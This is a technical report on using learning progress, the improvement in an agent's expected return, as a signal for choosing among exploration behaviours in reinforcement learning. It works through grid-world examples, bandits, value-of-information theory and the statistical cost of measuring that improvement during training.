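# Learning progress as a signal for choosing exploration in reinforcement learning

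## Exploration in reinforcement learning and the idea of learning progress

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Everything the agent acts on is called the environment. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward, but nobody tells the agent which action was right. What the agent can learn depends on what it has tried, so it must sometimes give up immediate reward to gather experience, which is called exploration. Learning progress is a proposed measure of exploration, by which the better of two ways of exploring is the one whose data improves the agent more.

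An agent starts in one corner of a square room of 23 by 23 tiles. It moves one tile at a time up, down, left or right, and the only reward is in the opposite corner, at least 44 moves away. A person looking down on the room would solve the task at once, but the agent knows only which tile it is on. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) tests exploration methods on a grid of this size with one reward diagonally across the room.

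### States, values and policies

The tile on which the agent stands is the state, and the four moves are the actions. The reward is 1 for reaching the far corner and 0 on every other step. One attempt, from the start until the agent finds the reward or runs out of time, makes an episode. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on, and most methods discount it, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes:

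$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the shortest route through the room has a return of 0.99⁴³, about 0.65, while a route of 100 moves has a return of about 0.37. Both routes end in a reward of 1, so without discounting they would have the same return.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return from starting in state s and following that policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Action values are convenient because the agent can choose its next move by taking the action with the highest value. A policy that always does this is called greedy.

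Q-learning, a standard method, estimates these values from experience. After each step it moves the estimate Q(s, a) slightly towards the reward just received plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. When the agent first reaches the far corner, only the value of its last move rises. The next time it passes the tile before that, the increase spreads one tile further back, and after enough visits the values rise along a path from the start to the reward. Until the agent first reaches the reward, estimates that start at zero stay at zero, so a greedy agent has no basis for preferring one action over another.

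The Q-learning update uses the estimated value of the best next action, even if the agent took a different one. An agent can therefore explore while learning the values of acting without exploration, which allows researchers to separate two policies. The behaviour policy acts in the environment and generates the training data. The evaluation policy is the one on which researchers judge the agent, usually the greedy policy under its current values. Many agents also store recent steps in a replay memory and draw from it when they update, so they can learn from the same step several times. The stored steps come from older behaviour policies, which is another reason to use a learning method that can learn from data generated by other policies.

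### One set of values, many behaviours

A table of learned values does not determine how the agent should behave while it is still learning. In *Adapting Behaviour for Learning Progress*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) define a modulation as a setting z that turns the values into a particular behaviour policy and stays fixed throughout an episode. Four kinds of modulation matter most here.

The oldest exploration setting is the rate of random actions. In ε-greedy exploration, the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it values most. The method is simple and can in principle produce any sequence of actions, but it rarely gets far from the greedy path. With four possible moves and ε = 0.1, the probability of ten random moves in a row in one given direction is 0.025¹⁰, or roughly one in 10¹⁶. Dabney and colleagues plotted the movements of an agent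 whose greedy policy walks straight down an open grid. For any ε up to 0.5, the agent almost never left a narrow band around that line. Even a fully random agent took very long to reach the bottom corners, because its moves kept cancelling out.

A softmax policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and T is the temperature. Suppose the agent has learned the room perfectly and stands in the starting corner. Two moves lead towards the reward and have a value of about 0.649 each. The other two run into a wall, which wastes a step, and have a value of about 0.643 each. At T = 1 the agent takes each move about a quarter of the time. At T = 0.01 it takes each good move 33% of the time and each wasted one 17%. At T = 0.001 it takes the wasted moves less than 0.2% of the time in total. The right temperature therefore depends on the scale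 of the values, which differs between tasks and grows as the agent learns.

Repeating actions makes random moves less likely to cancel out. In Schaul and colleagues' version, the agent repeats its previous action with probability ρ, which gives runs of 1/(1 − ρ) steps on average, or ten steps at ρ = 0.9. In Dabney and colleagues' version, the agent draws a random action and a duration n, where the probability of each duration is proportional to 1/n². Most of these runs last a step or two, but about 6% last ten steps or more. At ε = 0.1, the agent then starts a run of ten or more moves in a given direction about once in 600 decisions.

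An optimistic policy requires more than one number per action. The network of Schaul and colleagues predicts eleven quantiles of the return, which are evenly spaced points in the ranking of possible outcomes from worst to best. The greedy evaluation policy uses the average of these quantiles, while an optimistic behaviour policy gives the high ones more weight. Suppose one action always returns 0.5 and another returns 0.9 half the time and 0 otherwise. The greedy policy chooses the first action because the second averages only 0.45, while a mildly optimistic policy chooses the second. However, quantiles describe how much outcomes vary rather than how little the agent knows, so this kind of optimism can also favour actions whose high returns are due to chance.

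The four combine into a single formula. Leaving out a fifth setting, a built-in bias towards particular actions, the policy of Schaul and colleagues is

$$\pi(a \mid s, z) = (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)\,\frac{e^{Q_\omega(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_\omega(s,a')/T}} + \frac{\varepsilon(1-\rho)}{|A|} + \rho\,\mathbb{1}[a = a_{t-1}]$$

where ω sets the optimism, |A| is the number of actions and the last term is the repeat of the previous action. On a grid world of 96 tiles with lava in place of walls, they derived 31 distinct behaviour policies from one and the same table of values. Switching between them costs almost nothing, since the learned values stay as they are.

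### Why no fixed setting will do

Repeating an action for many steps helps an agent explore an empty room, but it can quickly end the episode if the floor has deadly mines. Dabney and colleagues list this case, along with mazes that turn every few steps and walls that an agent may push against for thousands of steps. Even so, on 57 Atari video games, the field's usual test bed, adding random repeats to a strong agent called R2D2 raised its median score from 16.44 to 17.77 times the human level. Adding a well-known bonus for novelty raised the mean but cut the median to 11.14, because it helped on some games that are hard to explore but lowered scores on many of the others.

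Schaul and colleagues studied the problem one setting at a time. Across 15 Atari games, with at least five runs of each variant, the fixed values of ε, temperature, repeat probability and optimism that worked best differed from game to game. The best value also changed within a run. Choosing a setting by its results over the first tenth of training often produced a much worse final agent than the best setting in hindsight. When an algorithm adjusted ε during training, it mostly chose large values for the first few million frames and small ones later, on a schedule that differed between games. This pattern also makes sense in the 23-by-23 room, because the agent needs to explore widely before its first success and then repeat the known path often enough for the values to spread back along it.

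Instead of choosing one setting, researchers can train on data from every setting at once. In the same experiments, this worked well when the researchers had picked the settings carefully. Performance usually dropped with a wider, less carefully chosen set that included agents that always acted at random, so the list of settings still needed tuning.

*State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that drawing the number of times to repeat an action from a fixed distribution worked poorly on complex control tasks, especially those with a lot of physical contact. Choosing the number by how new the current state was worked better. In language model training, an action is the next piece of text, the reward often comes from checking a final answer, and the main control over exploration is again the temperature. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*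 (2026) describes exploration at high temperature as broad but undirected. *Let it Calm* (2025) argues that no single temperature can be right even within one answer, because variety helps most near the beginning, where the model is least certain how to continue. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trained a model to set its own temperature and reports better reasoning and steadier training than with fixed or scheduled temperatures.

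### Choosing the behaviour that teaches most

If no exploration setting is right throughout training, the algorithm has to choose among settings as it trains. The simplest model of this choice is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine. A player faces several arms, each with an unknown average payoff, and sees only the payoff of the arm just pulled. The player has to balance the immediate payoff from the arm that looks best against the information gained by trying the others.

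A player who neglects the other arms can miss a better one. Suppose arm A pays out half the time and arm B 60% of the time, and the player tries each once and then always pulls the arm with the higher average. In one game out of five, A pays on its first pull and B does not. B's average then stays at zero while A's stays above zero, so the player never pulls the better arm again. Pulling B occasionally would correct this. If the payoffs drift over time, the player has to keep checking all the arms indefinitely.

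Each modulation can be an arm, but it is still an open question what should count as the payoff. The behaviour policy is there to produce data, and the policy that collects the most reward today need not produce the data from which the agent learns most, so reward, the obvious candidate, may not be the best choice. In the room, an agent that already knows one roundabout route gets a sure reward by walking it again, but it may learn more from an episode in which it looks for a shortcut and fails. *TGRL* (2026), a method for language models, samples answers to each prompt at both a low and a high temperature and uses the difference in reward to estimate the gain from exploration. On mathematics problems it reached an average accuracy of 69.4%, 1.4 points above a method that adapts one temperature for all prompts. This difference still compares the rewards that the two behaviours collect now.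 The more ambitious proposal is to define each behaviour's payoff as the improvement that follows from learning on the data it produces.

There is a reasonable case against using learning progress to choose exploration. Dabney and colleagues consider it a strength of ε-greedy that it does not depend on how learning is going. When exploration does depend on learning, a poor choice of exploration can spoil the learned policy, which can then lead to further poor choices. Dabney and Ostrovski, two of the three researchers, also co-wrote *Adapting Behaviour for Learning Progress*, so people on both sides of the question seem to take this risk seriously.

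Rewarding an agent for what it learns is an old idea, but early versions measured learning by how much the agent's predictions improved. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, gave an agent a world model, a module that predicts what the agent will observe after each action, and rewarded the agent when those predictions improved. An earlier design, which Schmidhuber dates to 1990, had rewarded the prediction errors themselves and so drew the agent towards whatever no model could predict. In a partly random world of 100 states, the 1991 design reduced the model's error on the predictable part up to ten times faster than random exploration did. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, applied the idea to robots and defined learning progress as the smoothed fall in prediction error over similar situations.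 Their robot, placed on a baby's play mat, first spent its time on what was easy to learn and then moved to harder things.

Schmidhuber wanted an accurate world model, and Oudeyer and colleagues wanted robots that could develop without a hand-written reward for every task, so measuring progress by the fall in prediction error suited both. Schaul and colleagues had a task and a score, and they define learning progress as the improvement of the evaluation policy in expected return. From here on, this report uses "learning progress" only in that sense and calls the earlier measure "a fall in prediction error".

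Prediction error and expected return can each change without the other. Suppose that lights along one wall of the room blink in a long but regular pattern. An agent that stands and watches them will predict them better and better without improving its route to the far corner. Now suppose that an agent already predicts the result of every move but has never found the reward. The episode in which it first reaches the corner corrects its model of the room in only one place, but raises the expected return from about zero to as much as 0.65 once the values have spread back to the start. Prediction error does have a practical advantage in such a room, because it can start falling with the first step, whereas the return cannot rise until an episode has reached the corner.

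## Learning progress as improvement in expected return

Schaul and colleagues define learning progress in two steps. They first score a change to the agent by its effect on the evaluation policy's return. They then score a behavior by the changes that result when the agent learns from the data that behavior produces.

### From a change in parameters to a way of behaving

Everything an agent has learned is held in a set of numbers θ, its parameters. In the 23-by-23 room these are the entries of a table, and in an Atari agent they are the weights of a neural network. Write π_θ for the evaluation policy that parameters θ define, J(θ) for its expected return, θ_t for the parameters at time t in training, and Δθ for the change that a piece of learning makes to them. The learning progress of that change is the difference it makes to J:

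$$LP_t(\Delta\theta) = J(\theta_t + \Delta\theta) - J(\theta_t), \qquad \text{where } J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[V^{\pi_\theta}(s_0)\right]$$

Here s₀ is the state in which an episode starts, the expectation averages over start states, and V is the value function of the policy in the superscript. Learning progress is therefore the expected return of the updated evaluation policy minus that of the current one. Both are true expected returns, which may differ from the agent's estimates. On a learning curve, which plots the evaluation policy's return against training time, learning progress is the slope at time t.

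The second step brings in behaviour. A trajectory τ is the record of one episode, with its states, actions and rewards. Δθ(τ, t) is the change that the agent's learning rule makes when it learns from τ at time t. A modulation z can produce many different trajectories, some more likely than others, and its learning progress is the average over all of them:

$$LP_t(z) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\theta_t}(z)}\left[LP_t(\Delta\theta(\tau, t))\right]$$

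Suppose the evaluation policy in the room takes a route of 100 moves, with a return of about 0.37. A greedy behaviour policy repeats this route, so the agent learns nothing and the policy's learning progress is zero. A more random behaviour policy fails in nine episodes out of ten, but in the tenth it finds a route of 60 moves, with a return of about 0.55, which the agent adopts. Its learning progress is 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.37), or about 0.018. The random policy's average discounted return is only 0.055 per episode, against 0.37 for the greedy policy, so ranking the two by return would favour the greedy policy even though the agent learns only from the random one.

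The same trajectory can produce a lot of learning progress in one agent and none in another. Suppose two agents whose values are all zero learn from the same first success in the room, a route of 100 moves that never crosses itself. Agent A updates the value of each move once, in order, so only the value of the last move rises. If it breaks ties by always moving up, its evaluation policy still walks into the wall at the start, and learning progress is zero. Agent B goes through the episode backwards and replaces each old estimate completely, so the value reaches the start in a single pass and the return rises from zero to about 0.37.

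Learning progress depends as much on when an agent learns from a trajectory as on its learning rule. If both agents learn from the same trajectory again, B gains nothing because it already knows the route. A also gains nothing until the hundredth pass, when the value reaches the starting tile and the return jumps to 0.37. Schaul and colleagues therefore call LP(z) a subjective measure of utility, and they want exploration to serve the agent's learning at its current parameters rather than an objective count of information gathered. As a result, no fixed list of instructive episodes can work for every agent.

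### What the gains of a run add up to

The learning progress of one update is J(θ_{t+1}) − J(θ_t), and over a run of T updates almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[J(\theta_{t+1}) - J(\theta_t)\right] = J(\theta_T) - J(\theta_0)$$

A sum of this kind telescopes, meaning that the intermediate returns cancel. If an agent's return goes from 0 to 0.37, then to 0.55, down to 0.50 and up to 0.65, the changes are 0.37, 0.18, −0.05 and 0.15, which add up to 0.65. This works only if losses count in full. If an algorithm counted only the gains, an agent that repeatedly forgot and relearned a route would keep raising its score without getting better.

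*Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this result to training language models, with a question as the start state and the reward for the answer as the return. It defines the improvement of an update in the same way and proves that, from a fixed starting point, maximising the sum of improvements is the same as maximising final performance. The proof uses little more than the cancellation above, but the result supports using learning progress as an objective, because an agent that maximised it over a whole run would end up with the best policy it could reach.

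The theorem applies to the choice of a whole sequence of policies, so it doesn't justify a rule that takes the largest available gain at each step, which is how a bandit would normally use LP(z). The sum also doesn't depend on when learning happens, so an agent that learns everything in its first thousand episodes gets the same total as one that learns everything in its last thousand. Measuring how efficiently an agent uses experience would also require the area under its learning curve.

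### Three codes and one prize

Schaul and colleagues describe their criterion as myopic and possibly prone to local optima. A small example shows how bad the myopia can be. A building has a small prize near the entrance and a large one behind three locked doors in a row. Each door opens with a code hidden in the room before it. The evaluation policy already collects the small prize by a roundabout route, for a return of 0.20. With all three codes, it could collect the large prize, for a return of 0.70.

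The agent can either try variations on its known route or search for the next code. Trying variations shortens the route a little each time and raises the return by 0.01 per episode for the first ten episodes. An episode is long enough to find one new code, and the agent remembers every code it has found, but the evaluation policy still goes for the small prize until the agent has all three codes.

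| Episode | Gain from polishing the route | Gain from searching for codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 4 to 10 | 0.01 each | 0 |
| Final return | 0.30 | 0.70 |

An algorithm that is given the true learning progress of both behaviours, and always picks the one with more, improves the route for ten episodes and ends at 0.30. Both behaviours then have zero learning progress, so the signal still doesn't favour searching. Without the small prize, every behaviour has zero learning progress until the agent has two of the codes. Better measurement would not help, because the algorithm already has the true values. It fails because it values each episode alone, while the discoveries increase the return only in combination.

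Local optima cause a related problem, because the return has to fall before it can rise. Suppose that after finding the first code, the agent raises its estimate of its chance of getting the large prize. Under its evaluation policy, it now walks to the doors and gets stuck at the second one. The return drops from 0.20 to zero, so the discovery that starts the agent toward 0.70 has a learning progress of −0.20. An algorithm that follows the largest gain will avoid this discovery.

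### The same problem in the value of information

Statisticians and economists faced this difficulty long before it came up in exploration. They considered a decision-maker who can pay for measurements before choosing among several alternatives, and they defined the value of a measurement as the expected improvement in the final choice. *Optimal Learning* (Powell and Ryzhov, 2018) describes a rule called the knowledge gradient, which always takes the measurement that would be expected to improve the final choice most if only one more were allowed. The rule is similar in structure to LP(z), with a measurement in place of an episode and the final choice in place of the evaluation policy. However, the knowledge gradient is an expectation under the decision-maker's own beliefs and can never be negative, whereas learning progress compares true returns and can be negative.

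It is natural to expect the first measurement to be worth the most and each later one a little less. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, analyse what happens when this is false. A formula in Powell and Ryzhov makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose that one alternative looks worse than the current best by a margin Δ, that the uncertainty about it has standard deviation σ₀, and that a single measurement has noise σ_W. The value of n measurements of that alternative is

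$$\nu(n) = \tilde\sigma_n\, f\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\tilde\sigma_n}\right), \qquad \tilde\sigma_n^2 = \frac{n\,\sigma_0^4}{n\,\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_W^2}, \qquad f(\zeta) = \zeta\,\Phi(\zeta) + \varphi(\zeta)$$

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. The middle term measures how far n results are likely to move the estimate. The first term turns that into the expected gain from changing one's mind.

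Consider a clinic that uses a drug with a known effect and believes a new drug to be one point worse, with a standard deviation of one point. Patients differ so much that a result from a single patient has a noise of five points. The formula gives these values, in points of effect for the drug that the clinic finally picks:

| Patients tested | Value of the whole test | Average value per patient |
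|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000006 | 0.000000006 |
| 2 | 0.000008 | 0.000004 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
| 25 | 0.025 | 0.0010 |
| 50 | 0.044 | 0.0009 |
| 100 | 0.059 | 0.0006 |

Testing one patient is worth almost nothing because only an extraordinary result would change the clinic's choice, and that happens about once in six million tests. With 25 patients, the chance of changing the choice is about one in thirteen. As the number of patients grows, the value stays flat at first, then rises steeply and then levels off, forming what is called an S-curve. A clinic that judged each patient's test by its own value would never start testing, even if a test cost almost nothing.

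*Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) suggests testing for this shape by comparing the value of one repetition with that of two. Returns are rising if two are worth more than twice as much as one. In the clinic, two are worth over a thousand times as much. The paper also describes the S-curve as almost guaranteed when a result can only be success or failure. Many reinforcement learning tasks give success-or-failure feedback, but the comparison needs care. In a room without randomness, a single success is enough to learn a route, even if the earlier failures taught little. The three codes, however, produce a threshold without any noise.

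Diminishing returns would justify a one-step rule, because when each observation adds less the more one already has, picking the best next observation every time achieves at least 63% of the best possible result. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, give this guarantee but prove that the value of information for a decision does not qualify for it, even in simple models, because a decision-maker may need several observations before changing course. Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, also had to assume diminishing returns to derive a performance bound for the knowledge gradient with a limited number of measurements.

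People still use one-step rules because the exact alternative, considering every possible sequence of observations, takes so much computation. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, report that builders of expert systems avoided this by assuming that only one more test would follow. They instead use the statistics of large samples to estimate the value of many tests together.

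Whether these rising returns appear also depends on how one measures the amount of information. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) traces their discovery to Radner and Stiglitz in 1984 and shows that they disappear under another natural measure. This result is of little help to a reinforcement learning agent, which must use episodes to gather information whichever measure is convenient for the theory.

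Frazier and Powell found that, because of the S-curve, it is often better to ignore some of many identical alternatives than to measure all of them equally. Powell and Ryzhov reproduce an example with 50 measurements and 50 alternatives. Measuring each alternative once works best when noise is low, but at the highest noise level it is best to pick eight arbitrarily and use all the measurements on those. By analogy, an agent that divides its episodes evenly among dozens of modulations may give none of them enough episodes to show a benefit. The problem eases with time, since Frazier and Powell also proved that returns diminish once every alternative has been measured enough.

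They also proposed a remedy, which Powell and Ryzhov call KG(*). It finds the number of repetitions that gives each alternative its highest average value per measurement, then compares the alternatives on that average. For the clinic, this number is about 26 patients. In the building with three doors, a block of three searches has an average gain of 0.50/3, or about 0.17 per episode, far above the 0.01 from polishing the route. The clinic can do this calculation in advance because it has a prior belief and a model of the noise. An agent that has never been behind the doors has no such belief about the third search, so it cannot use the remedy directly. KG(*) also assumes that the budget is large enough to finish the block, since two searches out of three would be worth nothing.

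### LavaWorld, where the true value is computable

None of this shows that one-step learning progress works badly in practice. Schaul and colleagues tested it on LavaWorld, the grid of 96 tiles with lava in place of walls, because the grid is small enough to compute the true LP(z) for all 31 modulations. The agent starts in the top-left corner of four rooms, and the only reward is in the room to the right. An episode ends when the agent touches lava. It can also end after any step with a probability of 1%, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99.

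The 31 behaviours combine three temperatures, three rates of random actions and small biases towards particular moves. They are fixed in the first experiment and come from the optimal action values for the task, but the learner starts with no knowledge and gets no benefit from those values. In this simplified model of learning, it learns nothing until an episode reaches the reward, and its policy is perfect from then on. A behaviour's learning progress is therefore proportional to its chance of reaching the reward in one episode. The results, averaged over ten runs, show how the probability of having found the reward grew with the number of episodes.

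A bandit that received the true LP(z) as its payoff came close to the best fixed behaviour. Before the first success, every episode returns zero and produces no learning, so the comparison bandit had no signal to use and chose uniformly among the 31 behaviours. A figure caption in the paper is easy to misread as meaning that the true signal led to uniform choice, but the appendix makes clear that the bandit without the true signal chose uniformly.

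Choosing behaviours uniformly can make the agent much less likely to find the reward here. If one behaviour reached the reward in 5% of its episodes and the other thirty never did, an agent that always used the good one would have a 99% chance of finding the reward within 100 episodes, compared with about 15% for an agent that chose uniformly. The problem of the three codes does not arise in this set-up, because one discovery completes the learning, so the behaviour with the largest immediate gain is also the best one in the long run.

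The second experiment is closer to real training because the values change, and the behaviours change with them. All action values start at zero. Whenever a move takes the agent into lava, the value of that move immediately drops by 0.1, and the agent learns nothing else. It moves at random at first and learns over time that many moves are deadly. How well it uses this knowledge depends on the modulation. On a tile where the agent has learned that one of the four moves is deadly, a softmax policy without biases or extra random actions still takes that move 23% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 11% of the time at 0.1. At 0.01 it almost never does.

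The quantity of interest was again the probability of reaching the reward. The bandit with the true signal came close to the best fixed choice. This time there was also a usable proxy, a payoff of 1 if the episode ended in a lava move new to the agent and 0 otherwise. Schaul and colleagues report that bandits using this proxy or uniform choice performed worse, although the proxy still achieved a large fraction of the true signal's performance. That is a respectable result for a signal that counts all new lava deaths equally, including those in rooms the agent has no reason to enter.

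Even with perfect information about learning progress, the bandit came close to the best fixed setting but did not clearly beat it. Its practical advantage is that it doesn't require knowing the best setting in advance. LavaWorld is also of little use for testing myopia, because an agent that knows only some of the deadly moves can still reach the reward by luck. Learning about one more danger on the way therefore usually helps immediately, while learning one more door code may not.

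Learning is heavily idealised in all the experiments. The agent stores values in a table, so updating the value of one tile cannot change the value of another, as it can in a neural network. Moves are deterministic, updates take effect instantly, and in the first experiment a single success produces a perfect policy. The bandit also receives the exact expectation LP(z). In an Atari game, estimating this for even one modulation would take many extra episodes.

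## Why the improvement cannot be measured directly during training

Outside a toy world such as LavaWorld, learning progress is "not readily available during training", as Schaul and colleagues write. The definition does suggest a way to measure it. For one modulation z, an algorithm would have to:

1. let the current agent play an episode under z,
2. copy the agent, including its replay memory, and train the copy on that episode,
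3. run the old and the new evaluation policy for enough episodes to compare their average returns,
4. repeat all this with fresh episodes, because LP(z) is an average over trajectories.

The agent would then have to do the same for every other modulation, always starting from the same parameters. It cannot keep learning in the meantime, because the results would apply to an older version of it. In the Atari agent of Schaul and colleagues, the network changes about once every 250 frames, or 40 times in a 10,000-frame episode, which is just under three minutes of play.

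### How many episodes one comparison takes

Suppose that returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of σ, and that learning from one episode raises the expected return by δ. If the algorithm runs each policy for n episodes, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). By the usual convention, a test should give a false alarm in only 5% of cases without a real difference, and it should detect a real difference 80% of the time. The true difference then has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the false alarms plus 0.84 for the detection rate), which gives

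$$n = 2 \times 2.8^2 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With a standard deviation of 100 and an improvement of 1, this comes to about 157,000 episodes for each policy.

These values are plausible. An agent whose return rises from zero to 20,000 over 20,000 episodes has an average learning progress of 1 per episode, and a standard deviation of 100 would be small for such scores. Schaul and colleagues trained each agent on 200 million frames, which is 20,000 episodes if each episode lasts 10,000 frames. Evaluating a single policy would therefore take almost eight times as much play as the whole training run. Their bandit for the full set of 57 games chose among 60 combinations of ε, repeat probability and optimism. Testing all 60, with one shared evaluation of the old policy, would take about 9.6 million episodes, or nearly 480 training runs, to make one choice. Averaging over trajectories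 would add to this total.

Measuring the effect of a whole block of episodes takes far fewer episodes, because the number of evaluation episodes required is inversely proportional to the square of the improvement. If every episode adds another point, a block of 68 episodes raises the return by 68 points, and 34 evaluation episodes per policy are enough. Generating the data and evaluating all 60 modulations then takes about 6,100 episodes, which is close to the minimum but still almost a third of the training run. This also only establishes that the agent learns something from a modulation, while the bandit has to distinguish between modulations. If the best one adds 1.1 points per episode and the next best adds 1.0, the design that needs the fewest episodes uses blocks of about 315 and takes about 28,000 episodes in total, more than the whole run. The agent could learn from all these episodes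 afterwards, but it would have to stop learning until the comparison was over.

### What shared random numbers can save

Part of the variation between episodes is luck, so an obvious remedy is to run both policies in a simulator from the same seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws. Sharma (2025) shows in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* that if the two returns have the same spread and a correlation of ρ across seeds, the number of episodes needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce the 157,000 episodes to 15,700.

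Sharma tested this on a simulated economy of 100 households, comparing learned tax policies with and without a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations lay between 0.68 and 0.99. When the government's objective combined output and equality, pairing made the confidence interval for the effect on output per head about ten times narrower, with the same 44 runs. In the Atari example, a tenfold reduction would still leave about 48 training runs' worth of evaluation for one choice among 60 modulations. Pairing has no benefit if the correlation is zero, and it makes the comparison less precise if the correlation is negative.

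Two policies with the same seed can get different luck because many simulators use up their random numbers in order. If one policy takes an extra step early on, every later draw goes to a different event. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, addresses this problem in training language models to use software tools that sometimes fail. Each draw is tied to a particular event, such as the second attempt to look up a given customer, so the same lookup gets the same draw whatever the agent did before it. Sakib shows that sharing these draws removes only the part of the variance explained by the environment's luck, leaving other sources such as differences in how well the agent copes with the same fault.

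Measuring the improvement directly also requires control over the randomness. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) assumes a simulator that has no random number generator of its own and takes every random number as an input. With such a simulator, an algorithm can turn any random task into a deterministic one. A robot on a real floor or a program that serves live users offers no such control.

### How much a single update changes the return

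The sample-size calculation treats the improvement as a constant quantity measured with noise, but for neural networks the improvement itself can vary enormously from one update to the next. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues studied this in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (2023), using simulated robots that learn to walk or run. They tested three popular algorithms, TD3 and SAC, which learn from a replay memory, and PPO, which alternates between collecting data with its current policy and training on that data. They saved ten policies from each of 20 runs per algorithm, 600 policies in all. From each saved policy, they made 1,000 separate updates, each using a different random batch of data, and recorded the return of each updated policy over 1,000 time steps.

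For the ant, a four-legged robot, the average return after an update reached about 6,000. Policies with similar average returns had standard deviations ranging from close to zero to more than 1,000. Many policies also had a long tail of failures, and in the worst cases roughly one update in ten cut the return to less than half its most common value.

Running more evaluation episodes would not reduce this spread, because the simulated physics and the policies were deterministic and every episode began in the same state, so a given policy always got the same return. The spread comes from how the return depends on the policy's parameters, which Rahn and colleagues call the return landscape. When they compared successful and failing policies that were one update away from the same parent, the two usually collected reward at the same rate until the failing one suddenly stumbled. In one task the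 fall ended the episode, while in another the robot got stuck with little reward, though it sometimes recovered. Returns also varied considerably after single updates on four Atari games, but the distributions of returns had different shapes.

For example, suppose that the return is 3,000, that nine updates in ten raise it by 10, and that the other one halves it. The average learning progress is then −141, with a standard deviation of about 450. To tell apart two modulations whose averages differ by 10, an algorithm would need about 32,000 updates for each, even though one episode is enough to evaluate each update exactly. The update after a halving may also restore the return, which would credit a gain of 1,500 to whichever modulation was used for that update.

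Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, explain how a deterministic system can behave like this. Two policies with nearly the same parameters start on nearly the same trajectory, but in an unstable system the gap between their trajectories grows by a factor of e^λ per step. If λ is greater than −log γ, where γ is the discount factor, the gap grows faster than discounting shrinks it, and the return can be so jagged that it has no gradient to follow. At γ = 0.99, this condition holds if the gap doubles in fewer than 69 steps. If the gap doubles every ten steps, their worst-case bound allows a thousandfold smaller change in parameters to reduce the change in return by less than a factor of three, so a smaller learning rate may not solve the problem. This result applies to tasks with continuous states and no time limit. With a time limit and smooth dynamics,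 they prove that the return is smooth, though it can still be extremely steep.

There seems to be a steadier trend under the noise. Rahn and colleagues took pairs of policies from the same run, often hundreds of thousands of updates apart but with similar returns, and drew a straight line between the parameters of each pair. At points along each line, they averaged the return over small random changes to the parameters. This average stayed roughly level or changed smoothly. An algorithm could try to measure progress in such an average, but Rahn and colleagues used 1,000 perturbed policies to estimate it at each point.

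Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, looked for a way to deal with the same distribution using fewer environment steps. Their analysis of it took 10,000 updates per task. If they evaluated each update for 1,000 steps, as Rahn and colleagues did, the analysis used 10 million steps per task, a sixth of the 60 million on which they trained each agent. To avoid sampling updates, they replaced PPO's critic, a network that estimates the expected return, with one that predicts the whole distribution of returns. They then penalised the agent in states where this distribution had heavy tails, meaning frequent extreme outcomes. The new critic learns from data that the agent collects anyway. They compared this method with standard PPO and with a method from Rahn and colleagues that samples the returns after possible updates and rejects updates that make the worst outcomes worse. The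 table gives the standard deviation of the return after one update, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Standard PPO | Rejecting updates | Heavy-tail penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

On Walker2D, the penalty cut the spread by 75%, which would reduce the number of updates needed for a comparison by a factor of about 17. On HalfCheetah, it increased the spread. Jabs and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps where the ordinary critic tracks actual returns poorly, and that critic tracked them best on HalfCheetah, but four tasks are not much evidence for such a rule. More importantly for exploration, the new critic predicts how much returns vary from a given state, not how much the agent would gain from an update. It can make the agent steadier, and so make its improvement easier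 to measure, but that improvement still has to be measured.

### Which behaviour gets the credit

Even if an algorithm knew the exact return of the evaluation policy at every moment, it would still have to decide which modulation caused a rise. This is difficult because the network learns from a mix of episodes played under many different modulations. The replay memory of Schaul and colleagues' Atari agent holds a million steps. At four frames per step, an episode of 10,000 frames fills only 0.25% of it, so a training batch of 512 steps drawn evenly would contain about one step from that episode. Before the episode drops out of the memory, the network goes through about 16,000 updates and the agent plays some 400 more episodes. The agent actually favours steps with large TD errors, which changes these proportions, but the training data still mixes many episodes.

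The benefit can also arrive long after the episode that made it possible. In the building with three locked doors, comparing returns before and after each episode would credit only the modulation that found the third code, and not those that found the first two.

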